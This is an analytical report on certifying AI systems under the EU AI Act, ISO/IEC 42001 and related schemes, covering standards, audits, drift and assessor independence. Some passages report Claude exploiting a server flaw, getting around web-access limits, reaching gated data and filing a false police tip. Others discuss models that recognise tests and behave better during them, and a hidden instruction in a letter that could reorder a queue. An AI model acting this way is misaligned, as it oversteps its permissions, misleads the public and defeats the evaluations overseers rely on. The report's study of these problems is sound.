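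A new paragraph in Article 2 deals with overlap between the AI Act and the laws in Section A of Annex I. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements can be limited because a sector law already gives equal or better protection. The overall level of protection must not fall. For the X-ray tool, the Commission might find that medical device law already covers most of risk management. Dropping the examination of data for bias would be harder to justify, because the sector law would have to at least match the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights, as well as of health and safety.

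Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. Legislators instead have to build the Act's requirements into the sector laws.

Smaller companies can provide technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The form reduces paperwork without lowering the requirements the system must meet.

### Where the standards stand

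The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a delayed draft can skip its final vote if the public enquiry result is positive, and JTC 21 then deals with any comments in the next version. A smaller group was also to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members feared these measures would undermine consensus.

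By late October 2026 the main standards had reached the following stages ("pr" marks a draft):

| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Trustworthiness: logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Trustworthiness: transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and -3 | In development |
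| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July, but most are reports or standards on other subjects, and only EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October. The standard covers the provider's procedures, so a company that follows it can presume that it meets Article 17, but not that its tool is accurate, secure or fair.

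The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, but would not accept it as a substitute because it found that the standard differs from the Act in its concept of risk and overall objective.

EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to citation. If the two drafts of May 2026 take as long, the Commission could cite them in about May 2027, roughly seven months before the obligations for hiring tools begin. Standards that reach the enquiry later will leave providers less time or arrive after the deadline. If standards fail, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it was not planning to, though it said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

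### How a body becomes a notified body

The Act's rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025. To become a notified body, an assessment body applies to the notifying authority in its country, usually with an accreditation certificate. It must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, must not offer consultancy that conflicts with its assessments, and needs permanent access to staff who understand the relevant AI and data. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence.

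The Commission's NANDO database lists the bodies that have completed this procedure. Bodies that already assess products under sector laws can reuse their existing documents, and the 2026 amendments introduced a single application for approval under both the AI Act and a sector law, if the sector law allows one. This could help the company behind the X-ray tool, which would otherwise depend on its medical notified body making time for a second approval process. It is less helpful for biometrics, where a body may have no earlier designation.

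### The objection about rights

Critics object that standards bodies end up deciding questions about people's rights. A bias standard, for example, may have to limit how much worse a hiring tool treats one group than another. People disagree about where to set that limit because some gain from a lenient one and others lose. A smoke alarm standard that specifies loudness in decibels causes less conflict because everyone in the building has much the same interest in hearing the alarm.

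Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the committee JTC 21 works. It wants the committee to publish its minutes and its members' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients. According to the Ombudsman, the group also complained that big technology companies prevail in the committee.

The group relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that the public interest justified access to such standards.

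The European Commission (2025) initially said that it was not responsible for the content that private standards bodies produce and could only decide whether to endorse the result. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted a larger role, which includes monitoring the work in detail and doing a final check. But it maintained that standards become part of EU law only when it cites them, and that the court's ruling on access therefore does not cover drafts and minutes.

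The Commission also argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications needs industry expertise. This is a good reason to let engineers decide how to test a system, since legislators could hardly write test procedures for every kind of AI or revise them each time the technology changes. However, expertise in testing does not settle how large a gap between groups is fair. The Commission could set such limits itself in common specifications and leave the methods of measurement to JTC 21.

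The Commission cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the Commission has no official statistics on whom the members represent and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. An "independent" could also be a consultant with industry clients, and the complainant wants to know whether that is the case.

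Consumer groups, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses have representatives in JTC 21. The organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. EU grants cover much of these organisations' costs, but the Commission acknowledges that the length and expense of the standard-setting process still make it hard for them to contribute.

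The public enquiry lets everyone else comment, though the accelerated procedure weakens it. If a draft skips its final vote, an objection from a patients' group can change only the next version, after the first has taken legal effect. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman sided with the critics on openness, and *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports her request to the Commission.

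### When providers assess themselves

The other part of the objection is that providers in seven of the eight areas of Annex III assess their own systems. The usual reply is that they remain accountable afterwards. A provider that signs the declaration takes responsibility for the system's compliance and must keep the documents for ten years. Market surveillance authorities can demand the technical file, examine the data, and order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. Under the 2024 text, a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving authorities false information, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

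These penalties are far heavier than New York's, but an authority still needs a reason to open a particular file. A rejected applicant should know that software was involved in the decision, but she cannot see how often it rejects people like her. Complaints will therefore probably reveal only some of the unfair systems.

Liability for a false declaration also depends on how precise the requirements are. If the bias standard let each provider choose its own measure, the company behind the hiring tool could choose one that the tool easily passes. The company's declaration would then be true, and the presumption of conformity would protect the company unless an authority could show that the tool breaches the Act itself. If the standard fixed the measure and the limit, an authority could repeat the test and catch a false declaration. Self-assessment therefore needs more exact standards than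 assessment by a notified body, which can at least question a provider's choices before the system goes on sale.

The 2024 Act includes a fallback in case self-assessment does not work. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas, but it has to consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

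## Certifying the organisation, the system or the model

A company that advertises "certified AI" may mean that a certification body has examined any of three things: how the company manages its work, one particular AI system, or a general-purpose model on which many other firms build products, such as the language model behind a chatbot.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. It applies to developers and to organisations that only use AI. The organisation decides which activities the management system covers, sets objectives, and assesses its own risks and the effects of its AI on other people. It must then act on the risks, check the results, audit itself and correct what went wrong.

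The standard has ten clauses and several annexes, according to *ISO 42001 explained*, a summary by the certification company DQS. Annex A lists controls, which are measures for dealing with risks, such as recording where training data came from or giving users a way to report problems. There are 38 of them, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*. An organisation does not have to adopt them all. It uses its risk assessment to decide which controls it needs, checks them against Annex A for any it has overlooked, and adds its own where the annex falls short. It records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, with reasons for including or leaving out each control.

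The auditor first reviews the documents and then checks whether staff follow them, as KPMG explains to its clients. Shorter surveillance audits follow in the second and third years. At the company that makes the hypothetical X-ray tool, an auditor might pick one complaint about a missed collapsed lung and use the records to check who received it, who investigated it and what changed, but would not run the tool on any scans.

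The organisation also sets its own objectives. Suppose the invented company decides that its tool may miss up to 15% of collapsed lungs in any group of patients. It measures the rate every quarter, finds 5% in group A and 10% in group B, and files the result. A rival with a limit of 6% finds the same rates, investigates group B and retrains its tool. Both could pass the audit, because each set an objective, measured its tool against it and followed its own procedures. An auditor could question a limit that the company had not justified, but the standard contains no figure to replace it.

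### Who holds certificates, and for what

Figures on ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are still rough. *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), an article by NovelVista, which sells training in the standard, puts the number of certified organisations at roughly 350 by mid-2026, based on unnamed industry compilations. The ISO Survey, which counts accredited certificates, should provide better figures. Its latest edition covers ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time, according to *ISO Survey 2025*, a notice from Global ACI, the body that now runs the worldwide accreditation arrangement. For comparison, the survey found 1.6 million certificates for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard.

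The holders have little in common. They include Dubai Police, according to Bureau Veritas' *ISO 42001:2023*, and the Saudi standards organisation, which uses AI to help validate laboratory data, according to BSI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certification in November 2024 and reported a surveillance audit without findings a year later. It says the certification covers four named services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. The auditors examined how AWS manages the part of its business that provides these services. They did not test the models, though a customer could easily think they had.

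The certificates can be clearer than the announcements. LL-C's *Certificate No. 450027* (2026), issued to the Danish company Auditdata, states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". It covers the use of AI to support software development, consulting and internal work. A buyer of Auditdata's software therefore learns that the company manages its use of AI in making the product, but not how well any AI inside the product works. The certificate cites version 2 of the company's Statement of Applicability, which a buyer would have to request to find out which controls the company left out.

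### A certified company and a false police tip

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. These certificates usually last three years, so it would still have been valid in October 2026, when the company reported a series of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access.

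*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a case involving the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model filled in the tip form and claimed to remember someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. A spam filter caught the tip. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

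None of this proves the certificate wrong, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that auditors found procedures for handling AI risks and saw evidence of their use in the records they sampled. It does not predict what Claude will do on a police website. If the certificate covered only the commercial service, it did not cover internal evaluations at all.

The incident does raise doubts about the procedures, assuming they were in scope. Anyone sending an AI agent to random live websites should ask beforehand what it might submit there, and the list of forbidden actions suggests that nobody had thought this through. Two months is a long time for monitoring to miss a false report about a killing. Anthropic did investigate, notify the agencies involved and suspend live internet access for its internal evaluations, which are the kinds of correction a management system is meant to produce.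 Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. An auditor at the next surveillance visit should examine both the lapse and the response, and might well record a nonconformity. But the police could not have learned from the certificate, before or after July, how Claude would treat their form.

### Certifying an AI system as a product

Product certification assesses a particular AI system. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), which launched work on ISO/IEC 42007, called AI systems a new type of intangible product and noted a lack of international guidance on certifying them. The accompanying draft calls for the system to be identified unambiguously, including its intended use, inputs, outputs and any components that assessors will examine separately. The scheme owner can name the eligible systems or let applicants describe their own within set limits.

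Smoke alarms of one type are all alike, but software vendors often adapt their product to each customer. Suppose the invented X-ray tool gives every scan a score from 0 to 100 and flags those above a threshold that each hospital can choose:

| Invented setting | Collapsed lungs missed, of 500 | False alarms, of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 20 (4%) | 950 (10%) |
| Standard threshold | 30 (6%) | 570 (6%) |
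| High threshold | 60 (12%) | 285 (3%) |

If the scheme allows at most 10% misses, the same program passes at one hospital and fails at another. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so misses never fall and false alarms never rise. The certifier therefore needs only two tests to cover every permitted setting, one for misses at the highest threshold and one for false alarms at the lowest. The certificate then has to state the permitted range.

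Differences in equipment are more expensive to cover, because a result for one scanner may not hold for another. The company would need 2,000 cases to test 500 collapsed lungs on each of four scanner models, and finding them would take about 40,000 emergency scans. If the company retrains the tool on each hospital's own scans, there is no longer a common type to certify. A scheme could then certify the retraining method and require an acceptance test at every hospital, though this would cost much more than one certificate for all of them.

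### The dispute over joint certification

The 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007 proposed "joint certification", in which one scheme would include both product certification of the AI system and certification of the organisation under ISO/IEC 42001. Early readers disagreed about this, and ISO/IEC recorded four views in the draft.

Supporters considered the two certificates together the strongest basis for trust, and each does cover something the other lacks. A product test measures how one version of the invented tool performs, while a management audit gives some reason to expect that the company will investigate when a hospital reports a missed case. But the audit needs to cover the people who develop the tool. If it covered the company's sales office and the developers worked elsewhere, a buyer would have two valid certificates with no bearing on each other. Even if the audit did cover the developers,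 neither certificate would cover the hospital, where the invented radiologists stopped reading unflagged scans carefully.

Other readers thought the label unnecessary, since many established product schemes already include checks on the manufacturer's management system. The drafters replied that such schemes may only note that a management certificate exists, whereas joint certification would use the organisation's controls in evaluating the product. For the invented tool, an assessor would confirm that the company has a procedure for checking its data, then ask for the actual check on group B and compare it with the test results. The drafters are right that this is better than filing a copy of a certificate, but a product scheme can require it without a new label. A new label might also lead buyers to think that two bodies had vouched for the tool.

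A more serious objection is that an organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, so its management system may fall short of what others would accept. Readers who held this view wanted certification to concentrate on the AI system. The invented company with its 15% limit shows that they are right that a management certificate cannot replace requirements on the product. However, a joint scheme could itself set the limit at 10% in each group, and use the audit to check that the company applies that limit to later versions. The objection therefore applies mainly to relying on ISO/IEC 42001 alone, and much less to a scheme that sets the important limits.

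The remaining complaint was that ISO/IEC 42001 was too prominent, given the EU's AI Act, and that this would make the framework less flexible. The Commission's choice of EN 18286 over ISO/IEC 42001 supports the complaint in Europe, since the designers of a European scheme would want to use the cited standard. The drafters had answered that international guidance must also serve countries with no AI law, where schemes will probably be voluntary and ISO/IEC 42001 may be the only such standard available. The guidance could meet both needs by naming ISO/IEC 42001 as one option among several.

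Certifiers are proceeding without agreement on the term. BSI already certifies organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 and is seeking designation as a notified body under the AI Act so that it can offer combined services. In Japan, a committee of experts is studying joint certification for AI, according to AISI Japan.

### A model without an intended purpose

Requirements for an AI system are based on its intended purpose. A tool that ranks emergency X-rays, for example, can reasonably be required to miss no more than 10% of collapsed lungs. But a general-purpose language model can do tasks as different as summarising contracts and writing software, and nobody can list all its uses or set a pass mark for each.

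The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, avoids this problem by focusing on the severe harm a model could help to cause. Providers can voluntarily use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models, but unlike a harmonised standard, it gives no presumption of conformity. Its chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

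These providers have to consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each danger, the provider normally defines **risk tiers**, which are measurable levels based mainly on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. As an invented example, a model might reach the lower tier for biological weapons if it answers textbook questions about pathogens, and the upper tier if it enables novices to complete laboratory work they could not complete with a search engine. The provider tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error.

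It then submits a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, its expected uses and intended behaviour, the evaluations and safeguards, and the reasons for releasing it.

This process resembles conformity assessment because it has a defined object and something to measure, but it does not end in a certificate. The provider also chooses the tiers, which is the same weakness as in ISO/IEC 42001, though the AI Office can question a tier set too high. The greater limitation for buyers is that the tiers concern severe, large-scale harm, so a model could be well below every worrying tier and still be very poor at reading doctors' letters.

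### What a company can inherit from the model's assessment

Suppose the invented X-ray company adds such a model to read referral letters. If a letter says that doctors have already treated the collapsed lung, the program moves the scan back to its ordinary place in the queue. If the model wrongly finds such a statement in 3% of the letters, about 14 of the 470 collapsed lungs that the tool flags lose their place at the front. The tool misses another 30, so the combined product fails to prioritise 44 of 500, or 8.8%. At an error rate of 5%, it would fail on about 54, or 10.8%, which would exceed a limit of 10%. The company cannot find either figure in its old test or in the model provider's report, so it has to test the two parts together.

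Some of the provider's evidence does carry over. The company does not need to repeat the provider's tests on biological weapons, as long as it uses the same version of the model and leaves the safeguards in place. It can also use the provider's records of where the training data came from. It cannot rely on the provider for evidence of how accurately the model reads these letters, whether it makes more mistakes with patients from group B, or whether a hidden instruction in a letter could reorder the queue, because these depend on the letters and on what the program allows the model to do.

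The draft of ISO/IEC 42007 advises the owner of a certification scheme to specify when assessors may accept earlier results, and whether those results may come from the applicant or only from a third party. The draft does not set the conditions for acceptance. Sensible conditions would be that the earlier assessment covered the same version and settings, applied the same requirement, and used inputs like those the new product will receive.

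Retraining can weaken a model's safeguards, so the original provider's evidence may no longer apply to the retrained model. This can happen with far less retraining than it takes to shift legal responsibility. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model if modifying it took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

The company may also struggle to see the evidence. The AI Act requires model providers to give firms that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The minimum list in Annex XII covers matters such as intended tasks, input formats and training data, but not the results of safety tests. The full Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the code calls for providers to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. For high-risk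 systems, Article 25 helps by requiring a written agreement on the information and technical access a supplier will provide, but a small company may have little power to negotiate one with a large model provider.

The hospital, in turn, can rely on the company's test of the combined product if its scanners, patients and letters resemble those in the test. A hospital whose doctors write in Welsh would have to run its own test if the company had tested only English letters.

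## Whether a certificate still holds after the test

A certificate describes an AI system on the day somebody tested it, but people rely on the certificate for months or years afterwards. It can go out of date when new attacks are published, when the provider changes the system, or when a hospital, for example, starts using the system on different patients. Some systems may also behave differently when someone tests them, in which case the certificate never described ordinary use.

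### When the provider changes the system

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a **substantial modification**. As *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) explains, this is a change made after the system goes on sale or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. The duty applies even if only the current user will run the modified system (European Commission, *Article 43*). The European Union did not change this rule when it amended the Act in July 2026.

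Changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Suppose the maker of the invented X-ray tool designs it to keep learning from new scans, and commits from the start to releasing an update only if it misses at most 10% of collapsed lungs in each patient group. An update within that limit needs no new assessment, but the company would need one if it started selling the tool for a different purpose, such as finding pneumonia.

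The Act does not specify how detailed such a commitment must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. A provider therefore has a reason to write a broad one. Even if the limit is precise, a bad version can pass if the provider may keep testing new versions. A version that misses 12% of collapsed lungs in group B has about a one-in-three chance of missing ten or fewer in a test on 100 cases. With four such versions, each tested on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, or require a second test of any version that passes.

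Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives examples from software that ranks job applicants. An employer might retrain the software on the latest twelve months of applications, or change the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page. The vendor might replace the language model inside it. Any of these changes could affect how the software treats different groups. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes count. CERRE suggests lists of both kinds, like those that already exist for medical software.

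Its hardest example is a hospital that links several AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive the ward alarms should be. The provider of the first system releases an update, covered by its plan, that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system is unchanged, but it now receives scores unlike those in its own tests and may give worse warnings. The patients' risk has changed although no single system has undergone a substantial modification. The rule does not clearly assign responsibility for testing the linked systems together again.

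International guidance was no further along in 2024. In the draft of what became ISO/IEC 42007, the clause on patches and updates consists of a note that begins "Not sure how to tackle this." The drafters ask how far a provider can repair a certified system before the system must be reassessed, and whether a certificate should otherwise last forever. They consider simply telling each scheme owner to have a rule. Even that would be better than no guidance, because a provider that fears losing its certificate may put off an urgent repair.

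### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed approach to changes after approval. Under a law of December 2022, a manufacturer can ask it to approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. A plan can cover both manual and automatic updates.

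A change that falls outside the plan or departs from its methods still needs a new submission, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. A plan does not permit unrestricted learning or new uses. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the FDA requires the comparison to use the version the agency reviewed, not one the manufacturer modified later. This rule guards against gradual decline across products.

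Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has been through this process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and before release the developers compared the updated version's results for subgroups with the earlier version's.

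Such plans were still uncommon in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised that year, 15 of them in radiology. The main drawback is that the manufacturer has to foresee its own improvements. Ferrario considers it unworkable in practice to anticipate every permissible change, especially for generative AI.

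### Reassessment at a measured boundary

Ferrario proposes monitoring a system's results instead of the list of changes. A provider would combine measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a few levels of trustworthiness, for example high, medium and low. Small movements within a level would have no consequences. If the system moved to another level, the provider or regulator would consider a new assessment. The provider would have to declare and justify its measures and weights.

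A measured boundary improves on the Act's definition, which applies only to "a change to an AI system", because it would also catch a decline that happens without anyone editing the software.

The combined level has the same problem as weighted scores. Ferrario would tolerate a temporary decline in one dimension if the others stay high, so the invented tool might keep its level after an update that nearly doubled its misses in group B but reduced them in group A. A scheme owner could prevent this by setting a separate boundary for each group.

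A scheme also has to keep its point of comparison fixed. If it compares each version only with the previous one and tolerates a one-point rise in the miss rate, four updates could take that rate from 6% to 10% without an alert. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, use a fixed reference for this reason. In one trial, they deliberately contaminated the training data of a program that predicts sepsis, and the share of sepsis cases it found fell from 72.3% to 70.2%. That was still above their minimum of 66%, but far enough below the original figure that their rules required clinicians to review the new version.

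### When the surroundings change

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relation between that data and the right answer. It can make a certificate misleading even if the provider does not change the system.

Suppose the invented hospital starts to X-ray every emergency patient with a cough. The share of scans that show a collapsed lung falls from 5% to 1%. The tool still finds 94% of collapsed lungs and raises false alarms on 6% of the other scans:

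| Per 10,000 scans (invented) | 5% show a collapsed lung | 1% show a collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs | 500 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 470 | 94 |
| Other scans | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 570 | 594 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 45% | 14% |

The share of flags that turn out to be a collapsed lung has fallen from nearly half to one in seven, so radiologists may well start to ignore them. Yet a certificate that limits only the miss rate and the false-alarm rate remains correct, because neither rate has changed.

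With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of correct flags is

(1 − *m*)*b* / ((1 − *m*)*b* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A certifier can use this formula to state where a result applies. If a hospital needs at least 30% of flags to be correct, the tool is suitable only where about 2.7% or more of scans show a collapsed lung. The formula assumes that the other two rates stay fixed, but they may change because patients with milder complaints may have smaller collapses that are harder to detect.

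### When a system recognises the test

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both. The best models sorted them much better than chance, though not as well as people did. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues write that models are getting better at this as they become more capable, and that they can adjust their behaviour. The paper offers no measurements of its own, but it argues for certification, and this point makes that position harder to defend.

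A certificate can be misleading if a product behaves differently when it is being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose, and investigators could look for it. A language model may learn in training to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anybody intending it, and there may be no specific code for investigators to find.

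A system that behaves differently when it recognises a test can pass a test it should fail. Suppose a hospital chatbot discloses private data in 5% of real conversations in which someone tries to obtain it. The chatbot recognises 80% of test conversations as tests and discloses nothing in those, so testers will measure a rate of about 1%. If they run 10,000 test conversations, the 95% confidence interval will be roughly 0.8% to 1.2%, and the chatbot will pass a limit of 2%. Running more tests would narrow the interval around 1% without bringing the estimate closer to 5%. Test results predict behaviour in real use only if the system behaves similarly in both settings and the test cases resemble real ones.

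This matters less for a program like the X-ray tool, which only scores images. For chatbots and agents, evaluators can make tests more realistic, but they cannot easily prove that a model failed to recognise them. A model's written reasoning may mention a test, but the absence of a mention proves little. Examining what the system did in real use is more promising, and is how researchers with portable equipment exposed Volkswagen's cars. For a chatbot, this means reading real conversations, which reduces users' privacy.

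### Surveillance and monitoring

Periodic surveillance repeats some of the assessment at fixed intervals. The ISO/IEC draft suggests that a certificate could state the date by which the next check is due. For the invented tool, a hospital that X-rays 100 emergency patients a day would need 100 days to collect scans of 500 collapsed lungs for a new test. After the share of patients with a collapsed lung falls to 1%, it would need 500 days, so one hospital could not complete a yearly test. With yearly visits, a fault that appears at a random time lasts six months on average before the next visit. Repeating the tests does not help if they are recognisable.

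Continuous monitoring can be much faster, particularly if it uses only the incoming data. Afdideh and colleagues tested whether their monitor could detect a change in patients by comparing records from two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, it detected the difference every time and raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the original hospital. The invented hospital would collect 500 scans in five days. But the monitor cannot detect a change in the relation between the data and the outcome, such as when the same readings come to indicate a different illness.

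To find such changes, the hospital has to check outcomes. It sees about 150 collapsed lungs a month, and the tool is expected to miss nine of them. If the hospital investigates whenever the tool misses 15 or more in a month, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a doubled miss rate within a month, with a false alarm in about one month in 25. At a base rate of 1%, the hospital would need five months to see 150 cases.

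The hospital can also count only the misses it knows about. In the earlier invented example, radiologists who relied on the tool overlooked 20 of 500 collapsed lungs, including 15 of the 30 it had not flagged. The hospital would record 15 misses by the tool among 480 known cases, or 3.1%, about half the true rate of 6%. To estimate the true rate, it would need an independent radiologist to reread a sample of unflagged scans, which is expensive because almost all of them are normal.

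EU law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor those systems while they are in use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the rules apply to hiring tools.

### Incident reports

Incident reporting costs less because somebody investigates only when something has gone wrong, and it works best for sudden, obvious failures. A review cited by Afdideh and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about AI devices in the FDA's database, and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness. Gradual decline does not count as a reportable event. At the invented hospital, each missed scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue, so staff may mistake a fault in the tool for a busy night.

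### Staged approval

Regulators can also release a system gradually and reduce the checks as evidence accumulates. In a hypothetical example, a regulator lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of mild skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

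The first stage prevents harm as well as measuring it, because a physician can stop a bad prescription. But by the rule of three, a perfect record with 100 patients would show only that the error rate is below about 3%, and 500 perfect decisions would lower that limit to 0.6%. If the system makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of the first 500 is affected. The short list of mild treatments therefore probably does more for safety than the number of patients. The same stages would be far too short for a system that prescribed heart medicines.

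Checking a weekly sample takes the least work but misses the most errors. Suppose the system issues 400 prescriptions a week, physicians check 20, and an unnoticed change makes 1% of prescriptions wrong. The sample has an 18% chance of including an error in any given week. Physicians would take five or six weeks on average to find the first one, and by then about 22 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

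If physicians choose which cases to check at random after the system has acted, the system cannot behave better for those cases, as it could in a laboratory test. But the count of patients is evidence only about the version that treated them. If the company replaces the model after the 450th patient, the new one should start again under full review, unless someone can show that the change is too small to matter.

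## Who assesses, and whether they are independent and competent

An assessor needs independence from the company, the competence to judge its product, and access to the evidence, because lacking any one of these can lead to a wrong result.

Suppose a scheme allows the invented X-ray tool to miss at most 8% of collapsed lungs in each group of patients. The tool misses 10 of 100 in group B, so it should fail, but three different assessors could pass it:

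- **Competent, with full access, but not independent.** A specialist laboratory earns most of its income from the company. It excludes four of the ten missed scans for "poor image quality", which leaves six misses among 96 scans, or about 6%.
- **Independent, with full access, but not competent.** An accounting firm accepts a second test, in which the tool missed only 3%. It does not notice that most of the patients in that test also appear in the training data.
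- **Independent and competent, but without access.** A university statistician sees the results of one test. The company ran five and sent her the best.

A hospital could not tell from the certificate that any of this had happened.

### When the assessed company chooses and pays

Companies usually choose their own assessor and pay the fee, as employers or vendors do for New York's bias audits. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the assessor may worry that a client it fails will go elsewhere next year. To keep the client without lying, it can settle every doubtful point in the client's favour or do no more work than the rules require.

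The best evidence on this conflict comes from a study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The formal safeguards were strong. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when one at a typical textile factory should have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

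The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
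- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The auditors' and colleges' results differed most for particles in the air. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

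The new system reduced false passes by about 80%. Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The size of the average effect depends partly on a few extreme readings, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

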